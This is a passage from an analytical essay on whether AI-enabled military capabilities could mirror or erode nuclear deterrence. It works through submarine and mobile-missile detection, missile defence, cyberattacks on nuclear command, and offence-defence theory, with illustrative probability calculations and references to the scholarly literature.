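The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. Let *r* be the chance that the rival goes ahead if the first state waits. The threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. At even odds, this is 2 when *r* is 1, 52 when *r* is one half, and 102 when *r* is 0. A shared danger can therefore deter almost as well as retaliation, provided each side believes that the other will wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on this trust, because a state that strikes first suffers retaliation whatever it believes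 about its rival's plans.

Tan also assumes that the loser of the race is at the winner's mercy. That seems too strong if the loser has nuclear forces that AI cannot find or block. It could still destroy the winner's cities, so it could keep its independence.

### No good defence

Mutual vulnerability also requires that neither side can shield itself. A missile shield that stopped 90 per cent of 1,000 warheads would let 100 through. Attackers can also get past a shield by adding cheap decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon notes that a desperate state could avoid the shield by smuggling small bombs into the country, much as gangs smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences.

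AI-assisted cyberattacks differ from nuclear weapons because people can repair the software they target. Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 50 large organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Attackers may have the advantage for now, because they need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all, though Ferguson allows that the advantage may later return to defenders. This is a problem for deterrence because nobody can count on either side keeping the advantage. A government whose threat relies on a particular flaw may lose that threat in the next software update, whereas missile crews in the 1970s could be sure that their warheads would still work ten years later.

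### From wrestling match to auction

When each side can destroy the other and neither can prevent it, the bargaining model does not determine who backs down. Fearon compares a conventional war between major powers to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide, and the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He says a conflict over vital interests between states with secure nuclear forces is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to run the greater risk wins.

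Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the two dispute an island worth 50 to A and 200 to B. A would rather give in than run a risk of war above 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent. B will accept a risk of up to 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. B therefore prevails even if A has the larger army and ten times as many warheads. But by the time A gives in, both have run a risk of nearly 5 per cent, and the risk can go higher if each expects the other to give in sooner.

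Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's. In a world without nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had another as an ally. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, has been unable to make North Korea give up its own and would take a terrible risk by invading. Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he would run a greater risk of nuclear war. But North Korea's conventional forces could also explain why no one has invaded. Seoul lies so close to the border that a conventional bombardment could devastate it, and no one invaded North Korea in the 53 years between the Korean armistice and its first nuclear test.

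In the auction, the side defending what it already has usually has the advantage, because it tends to care more. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons help states deter attacks but not extract concessions. The defender's advantage only helps if both sides agree on who is defending. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, Moscow and Washington could each believe that the other was the challenger.

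AI changes who would win a conventional fight more than it changes which side will accept more nuclear risk. A country that used AGI to multiply its economy and build far better drones could beat a non-nuclear neighbour more easily, but it still could not safely march on the capital of a state able to destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Fearon therefore doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a sudden large military advantage over a nuclear rival. He makes an exception for marginal territory, where neither side would run much nuclear risk and the stronger army can still win. Great powers have fought wars before when their survival was not at stake.

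### Who has it, and how anyone can tell

Deterrence also depends on rivals knowing what the other side has. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had kept secret. Some officials in Washington still doubted it until they saw more evidence, according to Iskander Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute. Since then, other states have been able to detect when a country crosses the threshold of testing a bomb. Missile submarines also deter because the enemy knows they exist, even though it doesn't know where they are.

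AI has no such line. Rehman thinks governments will probably recognise superintelligence slowly and in stages, and he recalls that China's cheap DeepSeek models surprised Americans much as Sputnik did in 1957. AI companies publish test scores, so in some ways outsiders know more about AI models than about warheads. But a government or company can keep its best model to itself, and a general can learn little about the next war from a high score in mathematics. A warning such as "we will act if you build superintelligence" is hard to enforce if no one can tell when someone has built it.

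AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. A missile submarine serves for decades, and a well-maintained warhead from 1980 would still destroy a city. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. Ferguson compares the American lead in AI in mid-2026 to that period, but Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have done so. If such a lead gives a military advantage, its holder has a reason to use it soon, and its rival has little time to respond.

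Armies adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories produce it. Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that electricity and other technologies with many uses took years or decades to spread. This delay stabilizes the balance of tanks and ships more than the balance in cyberspace, where an attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day.

The number of owners also matters. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them keep the warheads under government control. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are expensive and hard to conceal. Private companies lead AI development. Ferguson counts about five serious competitors, a dozen at most, and in June 2026 he found that their race was not meaningfully regulated. An order President Trump signed that month only asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary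 review before release. Some developers also let anyone download their models.

Deterrence by punishment requires a target that the threatened punishment would hurt. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and a threat to destroy cities would not deter people who do not govern any. Companies pose a different problem because one might refuse to share its technology with its own government, or hack a foreign rival and start a crisis that neither state wanted. Nuclear weapons also have no aims of their own, so officers keep them safe by controlling people, with locks and chains of command. The makers of a superintelligent system would have to control the system too.

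Finally, AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear warhead has one main use, and the whole world would notice if anyone used one in war. No state has done so since 1945, which gives rivals a clear boundary even when they are fighting. Soldiers, doctors and accountants use AI every day, so there is no comparable moment of first use to deter. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often the same in practice. Inspectors would need deep access to a rival's economic and military secrets to check that it was not using AI for war.

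| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without beating the army | Missiles fly over the front | Cyberattacks, and perhaps engineered diseases, can bypass it | Partly |
| Harm that is certain and easy to picture | Leaders know what one warhead does to a city | Damage depends on the target, its backups and its repairs | Mostly no |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Submarines and mobile missiles are hard to find | Data centres are large and stay in one place | Mostly no |
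| No good defence | A few warheads that get through are enough | Defenders can repair flaws, if they find them in time | Unsettled |
| Visible possession | Tests leave traces that others can detect | No test marks the arrival of superintelligence | No |
| Slow change | Weapons stay useful for decades | Leads may last only months | No |
| Few owners, under state control | Nine states | Private companies, some with models that anyone can download | No |
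| A clear line between having and using | No use in war since 1945 | People use it daily, in and out of armies | No |

Deterrence depends mainly on a rival being able to retaliate after any attack and on everyone being able to picture that retaliation. A rival with both features would deter attack even if weapons changed quickly and a dozen private firms were making them. Without these two features, the others would not help much. AI mostly lacks both, so a peace that rested on AI threats alone would be more fragile than the nuclear one.

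### Safe enough to fight a small war

The nuclear model that AI would have to copy has problems. The best known is the stability-instability paradox, which most scholars trace to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's work in 1965. When both sides know that neither can disarm the other, neither expects the other to start an all-out nuclear war. Each may then feel freer to start a conventional war, or even to use a few nuclear weapons. The Kargil war between India and Pakistan fits this pattern. Some analysts also think Russia's arsenal emboldened it to invade Ukraine, because it expected NATO to stay out.

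Taken to its limit, the paradox contradicts the idea of a nuclear peace. Nuclear weapons can prevent a conventional war only if leaders fear that it might become nuclear. If a conventional war had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of damage, the nuclear risk would add 200 units to its expected damage. At 1 per cent it would add only 10. Nuclear weapons therefore restrain leaders much less once they are confident that they can keep a war limited. The same would apply to an AI deterrent. Two states that each trusted the other never to launch a devastating cyberattack might feel freer to sabotage each other on a smaller scale.

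A more sweeping criticism is that nuclear states kept competing, contrary to the theory of the nuclear revolution. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) and Brendan Green in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) point out that the superpowers continued to look for ways to destroy each other's missiles. Earlier writers had blamed this competition on muddled thinking or military bureaucracies, but these critics think it made sense. Neither side could be sure of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because its forces' ability to survive one rose and fell as technology changed.

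Lieber and Press add that a small arsenal can be worse than none once fighting starts. Soviet nuclear forces in the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but in a war they would have been the first target, with terrible results for the Soviet Union. A country would be in a similar position if its AI weapon alarmed its rivals but could not survive an attack.

These critics still accept that major war between nuclear states has become less likely. Paul Avey starts from this point in his reply, *Just Like Yesterday?*. He argues that the critics' own accounts support the view that leaders fear losing control of a conventional war, and that this fear restrains them even while they compete. He also thinks the pressure to compete varies, because the United States has allies to protect around the world and a nuclear state with fewer commitments has less reason to race.

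Avey's reply is enough to rescue premise 3. But the history the critics describe gives little reason to expect that AI will produce a stable balance by itself. The superpowers constantly had to make their submarines quieter and hide their missiles better to keep their second strikes secure, even though their rivals usually needed years to bring a new weapon into service. With AI, the same work might have to start again every few months.

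## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

If advanced AI weakened second strikes faster than states could repair them, the present peace would lose its main support. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed this danger in 2026 with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They said a state could defeat a second strike by finding and destroying every enemy weapon, shooting down whatever the enemy fires in reply, or cutting the communications that carry the launch order. They expect deterrence to survive all three, though perhaps not if AI improves too fast for rivals to respond.

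### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so an attacker mostly has to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would fail to disarm its opponent.

AI might make submarines easier to find by combining thousands of weak signals from sonar, instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that look for wakes. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 300,000 equal squares. A sensor that detects 90 per cent of submarines and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty squares will find about nine submarines and give about 3,000 false alarms. Adding a second, independent sensor of equal accuracy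 and searching only the squares where both report a submarine cuts the false alarms to about 30, but misses about two submarines. Searching every square where either sensor reports one gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting all ten, but requires investigating about 6,000 false alarms while the submarines keep moving.

According to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, better software can't remove the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms, and defenders can make it worse by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He also thinks geography favours the defender. Russian and Chinese submarines patrol near home, in places such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where their own ships and aircraft can threaten the hunters. Seabed sensors and underwater drones are much easier to install and repair there than on the far side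 of an ocean, so they should protect submarines sooner than they expose them. The best hunters, attack submarines, are also scarce. The United States had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that advanced AI could undermine deterrence. Pimpale thinks that cost has always been the obstacle to a disarming strike, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford a large fleet of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, satellites that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow the submarines they find.

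Seawater and clouds limit how well satellites can find submarines with lasers. Even in very clear ocean water, blue-green light loses about half its strength every 25 metres. On the 400-metre round trip to a submarine at 200 metres, it falls to about 1/65,000 of its strength, and if the submarine dives another 50 metres, the signal becomes 16 times weaker still. Clouds block the light altogether. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Australian report *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that hiding might become impossible, but it looked ahead to the 2050s, so the two disagree less about the next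 15 years than their conclusions suggest.

Some countries' submarines have been easier to track than others'. Lieber and Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) notes that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the two had given no sound technical reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Both points can be true, in which case the danger falls mainly on America's rivals. But the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos, so it could have retaliated even without its submarines.

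China is trying to reverse this advantage. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that would make it harder for American submarines to hide in the western Pacific. Such a network could help China in a war over Taiwan without threatening America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere.

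### Missiles on land

China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges and netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than submarines because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and because China displays its launchers in parades, where anyone can photograph them to train software.

The number of warheads needed to destroy a missile truck depends heavily on the time between its last sighting and the warheads' arrival. A truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres after 45 minutes, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 57 warheads per truck, or 5,700 for a hundred trucks, more than three times as many as the United States has deployed on long-range forces. If AI and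 faster missiles cut the delay to 15 minutes, the area shrinks to a ninth and six or seven warheads per truck are enough. But if the truck drives twice as fast during those 15 minutes, the area quadruples and the attacker needs 25. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in speed on either side can matter more than a better algorithm.

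Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks those hunting for nuclear missiles have already gained a great deal. He compares the problem to the phone apps American car insurers use to track their customers' driving, which can reveal when a teenager has taken the wheel or how someone's driving changes after an hour in a pub. In the same way, an intelligence service could combine phone data, hacked networks, satellites and drones to learn a missile crew's habits. The comparison is weak because drivers install the app themselves to get a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones at home. Bracken also expects no advantage to last long, since rivals copy or counter each one.

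According to *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, radar satellites are unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe, because several countermeasures are inexpensive or already exist. A defender can put netting over roads, build decoy launchers, or attack the satellites, though attacking them might start the war it hopes to avoid. The defender doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to do this.

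However, hiding only works if the trucks are out of their bases. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack could destroy many of them there without any tracking.

Silos don't move, so their safety used to depend on concrete and the enemy's poor aim. Lieber and Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. This increase came from better guidance, without advanced AI. Silos remain useful mainly because their owner may fire the missiles before the attacking warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path can cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which leaves very little time to launch.

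### The raid on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that a state without nuclear weapons could destroy part of a great power's nuclear forces. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near air bases as far away as the Chinese border and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten heavy bombers and damaged 41 planes in all, including some that Russia uses for nuclear command and control. American officials estimated that about half as many planes were hit. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but the threat did not deter Ukraine, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

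Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers is good evidence that cheap weapons can destroy expensive ones parked in the open, and that a nuclear power's red lines may not protect all its nuclear forces. It is much weaker evidence about disarming strikes. Unlike submarines and dispersed launchers, the bombers were at known airfields, and in a nuclear crisis Russia could have moved them or kept some in the air. Russia was also using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so it could treat the raid as part of a conventional war. Advanced AI might let a state attack a hundred bases at once with drones that need no phone network. But Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites the same raid as a sign that a threatened nuclear state could smuggle warheads into its rival's territory.

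### How close to perfect a strike must be

Ukraine could call its raid a success although most of Russia's nuclear forces survived, but a disarming strike with that result would fail. If an attack destroys each of an enemy's 100 launchers independently with probability 0.99, the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 0.999 it is about 90 per cent. If the enemy has 200 launchers, the chance at 0.99 is about 13 per cent.

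| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 13% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 82% | 0.2 |

The success of a disarming first strike depends on how many launchers are likely to survive, which is the number of launchers times the chance of missing each one. If the defender doubles its launchers, the attacker must halve its chance of missing each one to keep the same odds of destroying them all. This favours the defender as long as launchers are cheap and the chance of a miss is hard to reduce.

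Silos are a partial exception, because the attacker can fire more than one warhead at each. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have a 99.9 per cent chance. Against 200 silos, 600 warheads would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, provided that the defender doesn't fire first and earlier explosions don't disrupt later warheads. Extra warheads help much less against submarines, because the attacker may not know where to aim them.

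Strategists disagree about how much a single surviving launcher matters. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of losing a city is enough. Others, including many American planners, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that being able to limit the damage makes their threats more credible. In a crisis, a leader who thinks the enemy is about to fire anyway may decide to strike first and lose two cities rather than 20. AI could therefore do harm even if it made a strike only 90 per cent effective.

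The table treats each launcher's survival as independent of the others'. An error or attack that affects many launchers at once can greatly change the odds. For example, if the attacker's software has learned to recognise the wrong kind of truck, it may miss 20 launchers together. An attack on the system that sends the launch order could instead prevent all of them from firing.

### Missile defence

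A disarming strike can be less thorough if the attacker can shoot down the surviving missiles. Suppose 300 warheads sit on 100 launchers and interceptors stop each warhead with probability 0.9. If all 300 were fired, about 30 would get through. After a first strike that destroys 99 launchers, only three warheads remain, and there is a 73 per cent chance that none gets through. If the strike destroys 90 launchers, 30 warheads remain and the chance falls to 4 per cent. A shield that would be nearly useless against a full attack can therefore look threatening to a country that fears being struck first.

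Stopping even 30 warheads is hard. A missile travels between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, at some 20 times the speed of sound. The defender has to detect the launch, work out each warhead's path, tell real warheads from decoys and hit the real ones. AI could help with all these tasks and design lighter, more agile interceptors. But software learns to recognise decoys from examples, and a rival can hide its decoys or stage misleading tests. Military engineers also have long experience with decoys and other ways through a missile defence, which the United States was working on by 1960, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*.

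Pimpale's case rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender spends to stop each added missile with what the attacker spends to build it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. That reverses if AI lets the leading state build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. His plan would put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as the American Brilliant Pebbles project proposed in the 1980s.

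Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. From the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he finds that research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the product 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level, not to a tenth. Pimpale replies that AI would also make components and production cheaper. For example, star trackers, the sensors that tell a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about products made in small numbers, but such savings require much more than automating research and administration.

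Interceptors in low orbit also keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. If only one in 20 is within reach when a missile rises, each usable $100,000 interceptor costs $2 million, twice as much as the missile. The rival can make this worse by grouping its launchers in one region, so that it only has to overwhelm the few interceptors overhead. Even a perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop a torpedo or a smuggled bomb. Of the three threats to retaliation, missile defence seems the least likely to succeed and, because everyone can watch a state build it, the least likely to come as a surprise.

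### Cutting the order to launch

A secure missile is of little use if its crew can't receive the order to fire. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, radio links and flying command posts. To disable such a network, an AI would have to break into some of the best-protected computers in the world, stay unnoticed, and then block orders everywhere at once.

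A successful attack on command would silence every launcher at once, so the launchers would no longer fail independently. Suppose such an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, and if it fails the launchers face the strike described above, which has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Against 100 launchers, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 37 to 87 per cent. Doubling the number of launchers cuts it only to 83 per cent, and no number of launchers can bring it below 80 per cent. The defender gains far more from adding separate ways to give the order than from adding launchers. If the attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of blocking each channel, the chance of blocking them all is 64 per cent with two channels and 33 per cent with five.

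Nuclear states already have such backups. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if the leadership appeared to have been killed. Fearon suggests strong encryption, printed tables of random codes, and air-gapping, which means keeping the crucial computers physically disconnected from other networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are simple and unconnected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. The radio links and warning systems are more exposed. Pimpale thinks hackers could confuse or slow early-warning systems, but doubts they could take them over.

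Fearon's main objection is that a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system would probably work only temporarily. An attacker who disabled the system for an hour would have to destroy the rival's submarines, missile trucks and silos within that hour, and would face all the same difficulties in finding them. The attacker also couldn't be sure the malware would work, because testing it on the real network would risk a war, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. AI is quickly getting better at hacking, which makes this the hardest of the three threats to assess and the one most likely to produce a surprise.

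### Why more data may not be enough

Some writers think superintelligence would overcome these difficulties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that it could find a rival's weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, think a rival's superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts their claim with that of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine". Software that can recognise launchers in images can also design decoys that pass for them or decide where to move the real ones.

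In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist makes the stronger claim that some of the search may be impossible for any computer. The difficulty is sensor fusion, which means matching reports from different sensors to the same real objects. If two satellites pass an hour apart and each sees 20 similar trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the first set of sightings with the second. Software can immediately discard most of them, such as those that would require a truck to drive at 500 kilometres per hour, but every decoy and every gap in coverage adds plausible ones. In a 2025 review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz traces Geist's conclusion to the limits of reasoning under uncertainty, which make total awareness unattainable.

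Winter-Levy reasonably doubts that the problem is strictly impossible to solve. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, and computers often find good answers to such problems in practice. But a disarming strike needs an almost perfect answer, and the enemy is trying to create the worst case. Fearon's version of the argument is safer because it depends on a lack of information rather than computing power. If a commander decides where to send his launchers by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the result before the toss.

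Fearon also emphasises that no state can rehearse a disarming strike. To be 95 per cent sure that an attack fails against fewer than one launcher in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. In peacetime, a navy can practise trailing enemy submarines every day and a missile force can test its aim, but neither can observe how the enemy would behave in a war, when it would use the decoys, jammers and hiding places it had been saving. A president who ordered a strike would have to risk his country's cities on a simulation of something that had never happened.

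There is probably a less than 5 per cent chance that any state will have a disarming strike it would dare to rely on against the United States or Russia before 2040. The risk is greater for China, which has a smaller though fast-growing arsenal, and greater still for North Korea. Lieber and Press also expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. But they think states can still deploy arsenals that would survive an attack, so they disagree with Fearon partly about how much such arsenals will cost.

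### The years before forces adapt

Much of the case for deterrence assumes that defenders respond to new threats in time. Some responses, such as putting up netting or building dummy trucks, take only months. Others take much longer. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If AI compressed a decade of sensor research into a year, attackers could get new tracking software long before defenders got new submarines.

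Winter-Levy calls these gaps windows of vulnerability, and they are especially dangerous when they open unnoticed. A rival can count a state's satellites and watch it build interceptors, but may not notice that the state has found a better way to analyse pictures it already had. Secrecy gives an attacker the advantage of surprise, but it also leads a cautious defender to fear a breakthrough that has not happened. According to *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, deterrence depends on confidence under worst-case assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise think that the mere impression that a state can disarm its rival could undermine nuclear stability.

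A state that fears a disarming strike can respond in ways that are more dangerous than the threat. It might let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, adopt launch on warning or build its own Dead Hand. It might also add warheads, and *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) warned of arms races for this reason. If such measures raised the yearly chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, figures chosen only for illustration, the risk over ten years would grow from about 1 to about 5 per cent. That is as large as the risk of a disarming strike that the measures are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to develop imperfect ways to manage nuclear risk, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than humans.

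A crisis would be most dangerous during such a window. Suppose Chinese leaders suspected, during a confrontation over Taiwan, that American software could track their truck-mounted missile launchers. Leaving the launchers in garrison would expose them to a surprise attack, but sending them out could look to Washington like preparation to fire. If American leaders believed they could find most of the launchers today but perhaps not next week, they would have a reason to strike first that neither side would have had a few years earlier or later.

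## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Great powers that cannot disarm each other might still fight a conventional war over territory that neither would risk its cities for. Whether such a war looks worth starting depends partly on the offence-defence balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines this as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need to spend $30 billion to take the territory, the balance is three to one. Higher ratios favour the defender.

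In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes the offense-defense balance from the balance of power. Germany had learned how to use tanks before its enemies did, so its tanks overrunning France in 1940 is weak evidence for the common claim that tanks favoured the attacker. By the 1970s NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had thousands of tanks, and many analysts thought the defender had the advantage in central Europe. Similarly, the first state to master AI weapons might win a war with them even if those weapons favoured defenders once both sides had them.

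### Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis made the classic argument about the balance between attack and defence in 1978. States arm to feel safe, but their weapons frighten their neighbours, who arm in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether weapons for attack could be told apart from weapons for defence.

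Suppose an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. If a neighbour adds $3 billion to its army, a state can restore its safety by spending $1 billion on defence, which hardly alarms the neighbour, and the arms race soon ends. If instead one dollar of attack overcomes three dollars of defence, the state would need to spend $9 billion on defence to stay safe. Building an attacking force would be much cheaper but would alarm the neighbour more.

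In a crisis it also matters whether striking first helps. In the bargaining model, suppose two equal states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If it makes no difference who attacks first, each has an even chance of winning and expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each expects 55 from attacking. No split of 100 gives both sides 55, so each has a reason to attack even though neither wanted a war.

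Jervis combined the two factors into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and strike first just as aggressors do. Europe's leaders thought they lived in this world in 1914. | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe with similar forces. Jervis thought most of history was like this. |
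| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions and get some warning, but aggression can still pay. | Doubly safe. Europe could have been like this before 1914 if its leaders had understood trenches and machine guns. |

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly, because the threat of retaliation protects a state about as well as a strong defence would. Missile submarines are especially reassuring because they are poor at hunting each other, so one side can build more without endangering the other's fleet. By the same logic, a missile shield over cities is an offensive weapon, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation.

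AI does badly on the second factor because the same tools can serve attack and defence. Software that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers, and a drone that watches for an invasion can also guide one. This matters less to theorists who doubt that weapons reveal much about a state's intentions. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes the dispute between defensive realists, who think a state may be able to show peaceful aims through its choice of forces, and offensive realists, who think aggressors have too much reason to deceive for such signals to be reliable.

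### What Europe's wars show

If Jervis is right, wars should be more frequent when attack has the advantage. Fearon tested this by comparing Europe's wars from 1648 to 1789 with those from 1815 to 1913. Adding up the effects of every new gun, fortress and road is nearly impossible, so he judged the balance by how the wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition as a sign that defence had the advantage and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that attack did.

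Armies in the earlier period spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and the average war between great powers lasted more than six and a half years. After Napoleon, mass armies and better roads, and later railways, made quick victories possible, and the average fell to about ten months. By Fearon's measure, attack therefore had the advantage in the nineteenth century. Yet, contrary to Jervis's theory, great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period, or 14 times per century, and only four times in the later one, or five if the Russo-Japanese War counts.

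Fearon suggests that an advantage for attackers can also discourage war, because it makes the result more extreme. From 1648 to 1789 no great-power monarch lost his throne after a war. From 1815 to 1975, according to a study Fearon cites, almost 30 per cent of regimes that lost a war fell violently. Leaders who fear losing everything have reason to avoid war. In Fearon's numerical example, each leader values a share *x* of a region at √*x*, so the first provinces matter more than the last. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, war is worth the same to a leader as a guaranteed 25 per cent of the region, and two such leaders can agree on any split between 25 and 75 per cent. If a stalemate that gives each leader half is equally likely too, war is worth about 32 per cent, and they can agree only on splits between 32 and 68 per cent.

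Two periods are a small sample, and much else changed between them, including how governments conducted diplomacy. Fearon's measure also can't distinguish technology that helps attackers from technology that makes battles more decisive for whichever side wins. His result is still a good reason to doubt that modest shifts in the balance have much effect on how often wars occur, but it does not show that an advantage for attackers causes peace.

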